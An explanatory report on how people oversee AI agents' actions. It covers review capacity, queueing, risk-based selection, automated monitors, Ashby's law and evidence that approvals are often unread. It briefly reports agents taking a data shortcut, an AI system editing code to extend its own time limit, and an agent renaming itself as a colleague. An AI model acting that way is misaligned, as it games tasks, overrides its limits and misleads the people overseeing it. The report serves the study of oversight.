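# Who reviews the actions of AI agents as their number grows

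## What overseeing an AI agent's actions involves

Human oversight of AI agents means reviewing what AI systems do on people's behalf, with the power to stop, correct or report it. Agents run commands, edit files and make payments, so their mistakes can take effect before anyone has reviewed them, whereas a chatbot only returns text that its reader can ignore. Laws, company policies and product manuals mostly address this risk with the phrase "human in the loop", which covers arrangements that have little in common, such as a programmer who presses "approve" before each command, a clerk who checks the invoices that software flagged as doubtful, and an investigator who reads logs a month after something broke.

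### Agents and their actions

Most AI agents today combine a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with software that connects the model to tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work in a loop. The model produces a plan for the task. The software, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's output into an operation on a file, a website or a database. The result goes back to the model as input, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

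In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A programmer can inspect an ordinary program's steps before running it, but an agent's steps are determined only as it works, so a reviewer has to check them as they happen or examine the record they leave.

An *agent action* is a step in which an agent changes or sends something, such as running a command, editing a file or making a payment. An *overseer* is a person who reviews such actions and can stop, correct or report them. An *automated check* is software, often a second AI model, that screens actions before a person sees them or in place of a person. Writers on the subject tend to use "oversight" for both human review and automated checks, but the two need separate terms because an automated check can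 run without any person reviewing the action.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh, uses a small task from a biology laboratory to illustrate the goal, plan and actions in an agent's work. The research institute Data & Society published it in July 2026, after Passi and Singh had spent time with a team that tests how well coding agents do ordinary lab work. The lab had filmed fruit flies while an LED went on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every video frame. The agent's goal was to compare the flies' movement with the light on and off. The right plan is to average each fly's speed under each condition, average those figures across the flies, and write a summary. Carrying it out takes a handful of actions, such as writing a script, running it and saving the results file.

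The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the team's tolerance. The researchers found only by checking its steps that it had skipped the per-fly averages and instead duplicated one heavily labelled fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom the primer calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer in an equally tidy file.

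### Before, during and after

A person can review an action before it happens if the harness holds the model's proposed command until someone approves it. Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, originally worked this way by default, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes prompts before the agent ran commands or modified files. In what is now its manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network, but can read files in its working folder without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

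An approver would have caught the fly shortcut only by reading the script closely enough to notice that it used one fly. Someone who approved only the plan would have missed it, because nothing was wrong with the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command.

Still, approval is the only kind of review that comes early enough to prevent an action altogether, and some actions require it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an injury caused by a robot can't be reversed the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment. Where an agent's work is irreversible, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. To avoid stalling everything, it suggests that the software hold only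 the action that needs a person's approval, along with whatever depends on it, while the agent carries on with the rest. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where an agent asks for consent after it has already done something irreversible.

People also do a good deal of oversight work before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes how they restrict what an agent can access and draft plans with it. Passi and Singh call this steering. It affects how much an overseer has to review later, though it isn't itself review because the agent hasn't acted yet. Steering also takes time and money. Ryo's colleagues argued at length over how much of the scientific method to write into their instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better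 with detailed instructions, but the run cost more.

The second opportunity comes during the work, when a person follows what the agent is doing and interrupts if something looks wrong. A good cue makes this much easier. Another of the lab's tasks was to label each moment of a walking fly's leg movement as stance (foot planted) or swing (foot in the air). Ryo's first check was a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition, and if they don't, something earlier in the analysis has already gone wrong. That takes a glance. But Ryo also described an error that the glance would miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors, the legs on the plot still alternate,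 and each label belongs to the wrong moment. (Ryo's team examines runs after they finish, so the example illustrates what someone could watch for. It is not a record of live monitoring.)

Speed is the other difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency stop switches will work well for agents that act faster than people can follow. Even so, as users of coding agents gain experience, they seem to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share passes 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from about 5 to about 9 percent of work steps. Anthropic plausibly interprets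 this as a change of strategy, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether users caught a mistake or had a better idea.

Finally, a person can audit the work afterwards, which is how the lab found the duplicated fly. An auditor is not under time pressure and can see the whole sequence of actions, but that sequence may be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it to check the answer would take about half an hour at an ordinary speed. Passi and Singh argue that asking agents to explain themselves is a poor substitute because their explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

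### Who the overseers are

The most common overseer is the user who started the agent. Users know better than anyone else what they wanted, and product designers rely on them heavily. But users may know much less about the system the agent is changing.

Someone other than the user often owns that system, such as the maintainer of a shared codebase, the bank that processes a payment, or the administrator of a messaging service. Chan and colleagues argue that anyone who deals with an agent, not just its user, may need a way to intervene. An owner can see a change without seeing the instruction behind it. Reid and colleagues observe that agents working for different people in one organisation already encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and code, so owners can also have many agents acting on their systems at once.

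Other people review agents' work as part of their job. In finance departments, employees commonly check transactions that the software marks as low-confidence. Cyprus Mail's *Businesses urged to rethink human oversight as AI takes on finance tasks* (2026) reports a survey by the market research firm IDC in which 70 to 74 percent of finance and accounting respondents, depending on the task, either reviewed exceptions only or kept people involved in most decisions. Because this figure combines departments where people see a small share of the work with departments where they see nearly all of it, it doesn't show how common each practice is.

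A company that builds or runs agents may also have a central safety team, which watches activity across many users and can spot patterns that no single user would. However, Chan and colleagues note that although many AI deployers and providers of computing power already monitor their systems, a company running one agent does not see how that agent's messages affect another company's agent.

Outside examiners, such as regulators, independent auditors and, in science, funders and journals, are the furthest removed from an agent's actions. They usually get involved late and depend on records that someone else kept. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent.

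These roles overlap. A programmer working alone is both the user and the owner, and a single payment might pass a user, a finance reviewer and a bank. It might also pass no person at all, because an automated check can replace the reviewer at any of these points. Anthropic added such a check to Claude Code because users who face constant prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. In "auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's proposed actions in place of the user, except for some low-risk actions that run without review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for several subscription plans in August 2026, and newer versions start interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode. A large group of programmers therefore now has to opt in to having a person review the agent's actions.

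Automated checks can be combined with human review. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer" made up of a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface through which someone can intervene. Passing an action to a person in this way, or from one person to a more senior one, is called *escalation*. Using a monitor to escalate actions saves reviewers' attention, but they see only what it flags.

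### What oversight needs in order to work

Putting a person at one of these points does not mean that the person can do anything useful there. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the job into monitoring and intervention. An overseer gathers cues until the evidence justifies stepping in, and then needs the means to stop or change what the system is doing. Passi and Singh split this further, into four conditions:

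- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail;
- sight of its actions and intermediate steps as well as its results;
- control over what it may use and do;
- intervention in time, before errors compound.

The lab had all of these when it caught the duplicated fly. Its researchers knew their field's rule (compute per fly, then average), they had a record of the steps, they could discard the result and rerun the task, and nobody had yet relied on the number. A reader who didn't know the biology might have thought the recorded analysis was competent, and the lab would have accepted the output file if it had no record of the steps.

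A less obvious failure of control occurs when an agent can change its own limits. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, the testers could set a time limit on experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiments faster. Foster recommends enforcing important restrictions through a small mechanism outside the agent, so that forbidden actions cannot run, whatever the model proposes.

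In the products that Passi and Singh examined, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and had neglected knowledge and sight. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easy to add, whereas a usable account of what an agent has done takes long design work, and partly because the market rewards agents that finish tasks smoothly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have almost none of the tools they need to do it. Because Passi worked on both, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. A person without those tools may still be held responsible for the outcome.

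The fieldwork is a close observation of one team and doesn't measure how often overseers catch or miss errors. But the team had advantages that most users lack. Its members were specialists who had designed the tasks themselves and knew roughly what the right answers looked like, and the duplicated fly still got past their first check.

Even when all four conditions hold for each person, people may see only some of the agents' work. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a day and people review 500 of them, its *coverage*, the share of all agent actions that a person reviews, is 5 percent. Coverage is limited by how many actions the available people can examine properly. It would be the same whether fifty employees reviewed ten actions each or one employee reviewed all 500. The reviewers' *stake*, what they stand to gain or lose from the result, is separate from both coverage and the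 number of reviewers. They might be managers whose own budgets the agents are spending, or contractors who earn the same fee whatever happens to the money. Hiring another fifty contractors could double the coverage and spread the work among more people, but none of them would lose anything if a wrong payment went through.

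## Fixed review capacity and the share of actions reviewed

*Review capacity* is the number of actions that overseers can examine properly in a given time. Suppose a company has ten overseers who each spend six hours a day on review, and checking an action takes three minutes. Each overseer can check 20 actions an hour, or 120 a day, so the team's capacity is 1,200 actions a day. The team can review every action if the company's agents take 1,200 a day, but only 1 percent of them if the agents take 120,000.

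Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is bad (harmful or mistaken) and that overseers recognise 80 percent of the bad actions they examine, which is their *detection rate*. The 120,000 actions then include 120 bad ones. A team that picks 1,200 actions at random will examine an average of 1.2 bad ones a day and catch about one, so about 119 go through.

For volume V, error rate p, coverage k and detection rate d, the expected number of undetected errors is

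V · p · (1 − k · d)

Here V · p is the number of bad actions, and k · d is the share of them that a reviewer examines and recognises as bad. At 1,200 actions a day, the formula gives about one undetected bad action every four days. At 120,000 actions a day, it gives 119 a day. Undetected bad actions increase almost 500-fold when volume increases 100-fold, because nobody examines the additional actions.

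The team catches about one error a day in both cases, so a manager who tracked only that number would see no change. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes the same problem in patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which respond to the errors they observe while unobserved errors rise with volume. Naito's condition for substantive review is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each item needs and C is the reviewer time available. In the example, L is 3 minutes and C is 3,600 minutes a day, so above 1,200 actions a day an institution has to leave some items unreviewed or give each one less time. The example assumes that some go unreviewed and that the detection rate stays at 80 percent, which is optimistic because tired or hurried people catch less.

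### Delays before capacity runs out

If agents have to wait for approval, long delays start before the team reaches its capacity. Suppose one overseer can do 20 reviews an hour. In the simplest queueing model, actions arrive at random moments, review times vary randomly around the three-minute average, and the overseer reviews actions in the order they arrive. The average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of reviews the overseer can do in an hour and λ is the average number of arrivals in an hour. With 10 arrivals an hour, the delay is 6 minutes. With 15 it is 12 minutes, and with 19 it is an hour, even though the overseer is idle 5 percent of the time. With 20, the queue grows without limit.

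Backlogs last longer near capacity because an overseer can't use idle time to review actions that haven't arrived yet. If nothing arrives for ten minutes and then four actions arrive together, the overseer still has all four to review. At low load, another lull soon comes and the overseer catches up, but near capacity there are few lulls in which to do so.

Sharing a queue greatly shortens the delay. If all ten overseers draw from one queue and 190 actions arrive each hour, the load is the same 95 percent, but the average delay is about 8 minutes because an overseer is nearly always about to finish a review. The delay reaches an hour only when arrivals rise to about 199 an hour, just under the capacity of 200. A large team can therefore safely run closer to its limit, but when it does, a 5 percent rise in arrivals is enough to turn a short delay into a long one.

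Uneven review times make the delay worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that splits the average wait before review starts into three factors:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. With one overseer and 15 arrivals an hour, ρ is 0.75 and the congestion factor is 3. In the simplest model the middle factor is 1, so on average an action waits 9 minutes and then takes 3 to review. If 95 percent of reviews take 1 minute and 5 percent take 41, the average review still takes 3 minutes, but the middle factor rises to about 4.7 and the average wait to more than 40 minutes. Agents' work could easily look like this, with many trivial edits and an occasional one that needs investigation.

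Bartolucci and Vivo also show that, in their model, a sensible reviewer with a congested queue raises the risk threshold for checking an item and lets more through unread, because every minute spent on one item delays all the others. They didn't observe actual reviewers, but an employer has the same incentive. If all 120,000 actions in the example needed approval, 118,800 would still be waiting after the first day, which is 99 days of work for the team. No company would run agents that way for long. It would let most actions proceed without approval, so the overload would reduce the share of actions reviewed instead of causing delays.

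### Choosing which actions to review

A team that can review only 1 percent of actions can pick the riskiest ones instead of choosing at random. Suppose an automated check ranks the 120,000 actions by risk, and the top 1,200 contain 70 percent of the bad ones. Overseers then examine 84 bad actions and catch about 67, which is about 70 times as many as they would catch by reviewing 1,200 actions at random. In the formula, k now stands for the share of *bad* actions that reach a person, which is 0.7. About 53 bad actions still go undetected, because the check didn't select 36 of them and overseers missed the other 17.

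In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a check that scores coding agents' actions from 0 to 100 for risk, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. On 125 hand-labelled actions, the check caught every dangerous action only when it also sent nearly every safe one to a person. Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, including disguised commands, so ordinary actions should be easier to sort. Even a weak check may help. Turan also simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 50 reviews and then tires. When this reviewer reviewed every action, 39 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22 percent when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72 percent of actions. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so the direction of the result matters more than the percentages.

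Good selection also uses up capacity, because someone has to deal with the errors that reviewers find. Naito counts this work as part of each item's load. If each error takes half an hour to correct, reviewers who sample at random lose little time, since they catch only one a day. The selective reviewers catch one in every 18 reviews, so corrections raise their average time per review from 3 minutes to about 4.7. The team can then do only about 770 reviews a day, unless somebody else makes the corrections.

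Random review does let the team estimate the total number of bad actions. In a month of 20 working days, the team would catch about 19. Dividing that by the detection rate and by the share of actions reviewed gives an estimate of 2,400 bad actions that month, give or take 25%. The team can't make that estimate from cases selected by the check. If the check doesn't recognise some kind of error, such as a payment to a supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed, no overseer sees those payments, and the number of errors caught doesn't show that any were missed.

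Combining the two methods reduces this weakness. Suppose the team gives 1,000 reviews to the check's top-ranked actions and 200 to a random draw from the rest. If the ranking is at all accurate, the 200 selected actions that the team drops are the least likely to be bad, so it loses at most a sixth of its catches and still finds at least 56 bad actions a day. The random draw finds an error that the check missed about once every three working weeks. This is slow, but a quarter's results are enough to distinguish a check that misses 50 bad actions a day from one that misses two.

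A company could also select actions for review by how much damage they could do, regardless of how suspicious they look. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) classified nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through Anthropic's programming interface and found that only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the 120,000 actions in the example would include 960 irreversible ones, and ten overseers could review all of them with 240 reviews to spare. This estimate is probably too optimistic. Tool calls include steps that only look something up, so the irreversible share of actions that change or send something must be higher. About half of the sample was software engineering, where undoing a change is relatively easy. Irreversible actions may also take more than three minutes each to review, and reversible actions can still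 do lasting damage if nobody notices an error in time.

None of these methods works well for failures that only become visible when a reader connects several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. The renaming and the message were the only actions that changed or sent anything, and a random sample of 1 percent has about a 2 percent chance of including either of them. An overseer whose sample included only the message would see a question addressed to Alex and have to notice that someone else had received it.

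Wang and colleagues also had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered about 18 percent of the way through a run, and its visible symptom came much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and someone reading the whole record could have used it. Reading a whole run takes longer than reading one action, but the reader doesn't have to work out the context again for every step.

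### How far capacity can grow

So far the team has had ten people who need three minutes per action, but both numbers could change. The table shows the effect of changing them when agents take 120,000 actions a day, assuming random review and an unchanged detection rate.

| Team | Reviews a day | Coverage | Bad actions caught, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten overseers, three minutes per action | 1,200 | 1% | 1 |
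| Twenty overseers | 2,400 | 2% | 2 |
| Ten overseers, one minute per action | 3,600 | 3% | 3 |
| Twenty overseers, one minute per action | 7,200 | 6% | 6 |
| 1,000 overseers, three minutes per action | 120,000 | 100% | 96 |

Doubling the staff and tripling their speed together achieve far less than the automated check did with the original team. The gain from speed is also doubtful. If reviewing each action in one minute cuts the detection rate from 80 percent to below 27 percent, the team catches fewer errors than before, even though it reviews three times as many actions. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that suggests a similar effect. When a promotion leaves examiners less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

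Hiring more reviewers may also add very little capacity if the hard cases still go to the same few people. Bartolucci and Vivo interpret capacity as the attention of the scarcest reviewers, often a few senior specialists. How scarce those reviewers are depends on the field. Reid and colleagues note that software can often be tested by running it, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner.

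Tools that help overseers read faster should be credited only with the time they save overall. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI assistance relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus the expected time spent on later repairs is less than the time the work took before. Their result concerns whole tasks, but the same accounting applies to review tools. Suppose a tool summarises each action and cuts review from three minutes to two. If an extra 2 percent of actions come back for an hour of repair by the same team, each action takes 3.2 minutes of the team's time on average, so the team can handle fewer actions than before.

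Naito's main result is that if load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity by a constant amount, load eventually overtakes capacity, however large the initial margin. If capacity is otherwise constant, multiplying it by κ delays that date by ln κ / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of load. At 30 percent growth, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95 percent of the load delays it by 11.4. If agents' actions doubled every year, doubling the team would delay it by exactly one year. Capacity keeps up indefinitely only if it grows by the same percentage as the load. Naito therefore favours slowing the growth of load by limiting what enters review.

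The mathematics is simple and correct, but how far it applies to AI agents is less clear. Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis and restricts the argument to fields where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can establish whether the work is right. That roughly describes a bank receiving payments from other people's agents, but not a company running its own agents, which can decide how many to run and can test much of its code automatically.

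The need for human attention can change too. *When Should AI Agents Ask? (2026)* models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can look for missing information itself, even after asking the person, so some requests are resolved before anyone answers them. More accurate agents would also reduce the need for review. If the error rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, 120,000 actions would contain 1.2 bad ones, the same number as 1,200 actions did at the start. The company would have trouble confirming the improvement, though, because random review would then catch an error only about once every 100 days.

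Use of agents is growing quickly. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This figure is a share of projects, so it doesn't give the growth rate of actions used in Naito's formula.

### The argument from requisite variety

Some writers go further and argue that human oversight without machine help must fail, however many people do it. They base this on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby imagines a game in which a player called D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. A second player, the regulator R, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, and R tries to keep the number of different outcomes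 as small as possible. Ashby assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice. If D has nine rows and R has three columns, each outcome can appear in at most three rows, so R can't get below 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. On a logarithmic scale, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of R's responses.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) apply this to companies' AI agents. They argue that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents and tools, while the variety a person can handle is fixed, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They propose using tools such as automated triage to multiply the variety a person can handle by a gain G, until it at least matches the agents' peak variety.

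Ashby's law doesn't prove this conclusion, though it may well be right for large fleets of agents. An overseer who can approve or block payments might see one with the wrong recipient, one with the wrong amount, and one that is a duplicate. Approving them leads to three different bad outcomes, but blocking them leads to the same outcome each time, which is that no money moves. The "block" column therefore repeats an outcome, which Ashby's condition rules out because it makes the game too easy for R. Stopping the action is a single response that can deal with any number of different errors.

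An overseer who blocked everything would be useless. Deciding which payments to block is harder and takes information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot (2026)*, in a discussion of AI models that grade other models, quotes another of Ashby's results, that a regulator's capacity can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. This result does apply to human review, since a person who has learned nothing about 118,800 of the day's actions can't pick out the bad ones among them. But the arithmetic of the ten overseers already shows this coverage problem without Ashby's result.

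Telukunta and colleagues also state the requirement in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O). H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, H(A) is that of the agents' behaviour, and H(A | O) is what remains uncertain about the agents once the state of the oversight system is known. The right-hand side is the information that the two have in common, which can't exceed H(O). The inequality is therefore true of every oversight system, including one that never does anything, for which both sides are zero. Because it can't distinguish adequate oversight from inadequate oversight, the argument has to rest on the inequality with G, which requires measuring the variety of people and agents on the same scale.

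The law also allows for protection that requires no response from anyone. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for this "buffering" and points out that the popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as its environment, is false in general. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment with only two options, moving randomly more or less. Ashby's example of a passive defence is the tortoise's shell. For an AI agent, a spending limit or an isolated test environment can also work this way, stopping many kinds of damage without anyone having to identify them.

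Other applications of the law are more careful. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings (2026)* uses it to argue that a one-off audit can't be the only oversight of agents that keep choosing new courses of action, but describes this as an application of the law, not a proof. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* counts only what a controller will do, not everything it can do. By that measure, an overseer who has the authority to stop, correct or report an action, but only has time to click "approve", contributes very little variety.

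Ashby concluded that a regulator with fixed capacity faces an absolute limit on how much of a very large system it can regulate, so it should get close to that limit and choose where to spend its effort. An ecologist, for example, might control outbreaks of a disease but not its spread. Foster treats the supervision of hundreds of agents similarly, as a question of which ones deserve scrutiny.

### What users of coding agents do

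Anthropic's study of February 2026 found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more. This may not be purely a change of strategy. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so some users may only have become experienced before they changed the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about a third, the category closest to catching a mistake. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who had enough help to carry on alone.

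People are less involved in more complex tasks, which are also the hardest to check afterwards. In Anthropic's programming interface, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

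The share of actions that people review is probably much lower than these percentages. Anthropic treats them as upper bounds because its manual checks found that Claude, which did the classifying, sometimes classified a person as involved when there was none. A person can also take part in a conversation with an agent without examining a particular action. But the figures also leave out reviews that customers carry out later in their own systems, which Anthropic can't see.

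On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The agent therefore already helps select what a person sees, though Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted working time per turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

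Less intervention doesn't always mean worse oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agents, but limited review capacity also supports it, since a fixed number of reviewers can't check every action at high volumes.

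The study predates Claude Code's switch to auto mode as the default for many users. More recent numbers come from Cursor, a company whose code editor includes an agent. In its "Auto-review" mode, permission lists and isolated environments cover most actions, and an automated check examines the rest. The check blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to proceed without involving the user. Only about 7 percent of chats interrupt the user even once. The rate could be this low because the system is excellent at selecting which actions users need to see, or because the check lets too much through. To tell which, one would need to know the share of bad actions that never reaches a person, which was 30 percent in the example of the ten overseers.

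## Recorded review and effective review

When a user clicks "approve", the software records an approval, and the record looks the same whether the user studied the command or clicked without reading it. *Effective review* is review that would have changed the outcome had the action been wrong. The approval of a harmless action doesn't show whether the review was effective, because attentive and inattentive reviewers would both approve it. A high approval rate doesn't show this either, because even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of actions if one in 1,000 is bad.

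A more direct test is to insert a known bad action, called a *planted case*, among the real ones and see whether the overseer stops it.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

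The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers blocked. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

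A company whose users approve every action by hand records 100 percent review coverage. If those users detect 13.6 percent of bad actions, the company stops no more of them than it would by reviewing a random 17 percent of all actions at the 80 percent detection rate assumed earlier for the ten overseers.

The testers would also have added little protection if they had reviewed commands after the software check. The check missed 116 commands, and testers caught about 5 percent of those, compared with about 15 percent of the commands it blocked. The commands the software missed were therefore also harder for people to recognise.

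The company was testing its own product, and it benefits commercially if users let agents run for longer without interruption. Testers also had no code of their own to lose, and a destructive command does little harm in a disposable workspace, so some may have approved commands they would have refused at work. A high catch rate alone doesn't prove much either, since a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. But an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless calls when Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The exact size of the gap between people and software is uncertain, but indiscriminate blocking doesn't explain it.

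### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. The company takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. That is plausible, though users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, such as preferring a different design. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

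The company also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

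This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also depend on what gets a session flagged. If a blocked attempt is enough to flag a session, auto mode would add many harmless sessions to the flagged pool, and its percentage would fall. The figures show that people approved actions that caused serious damage in real projects, but they don't establish that auto mode makes such damage 2.6 times less likely.

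Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approvals involve little review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 percent) and the rest (67 percent), and the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who reads every line of the finished program can still miss a command that deleted data or exposed a password along the way, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

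### Why people miss bad actions

Fatigue is the most familiar explanation. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) called reading and approving each request "exhausting". In the survey that followed, 33.6 percent of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default. The fall in the share of dangerous commands caught, from 17 to 5 percent in the 1,053-tester experiment, is consistent with fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early in their sessions.

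Rare errors would discourage even a tireless overseer from reading carefully. If one action in 1,000 is bad and checking each action takes three minutes, an overseer would encounter a bad action once every 50 hours of work, on average. If agents improved until one action in 100,000 was bad, it would take 5,000 hours. Each harmless action also gives the overseer more reason to expect the next to be harmless.

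People block a much larger share of bad actions when such actions are common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60 percent of the seven. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who each saw one dangerous command in a session, blocked 13.6 percent. Rarity probably accounts for part of this difference, but the actions and the instructions differed too. To measure the effect of rarity, an experiment would have to vary only the share of bad actions.

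*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, is a separate problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly trust returns after a failure. They had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed automatic checks in two, and passed the checks with a silent defect in two. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. A single success may therefore undo the caution that a failure produces. The evidence is thin, since only six people contributed to the second figure, and participants did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

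Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to protect people either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect warnings to help much, though it doesn't mean that awareness causes carelessness.

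Reviewers can also rely on trust when they lack the knowledge to judge the work. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had been unfamiliar with a month earlier. The developer reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". This would be recorded as a complete review, but someone new to Go may not have been able to recognise a subtle mistake.

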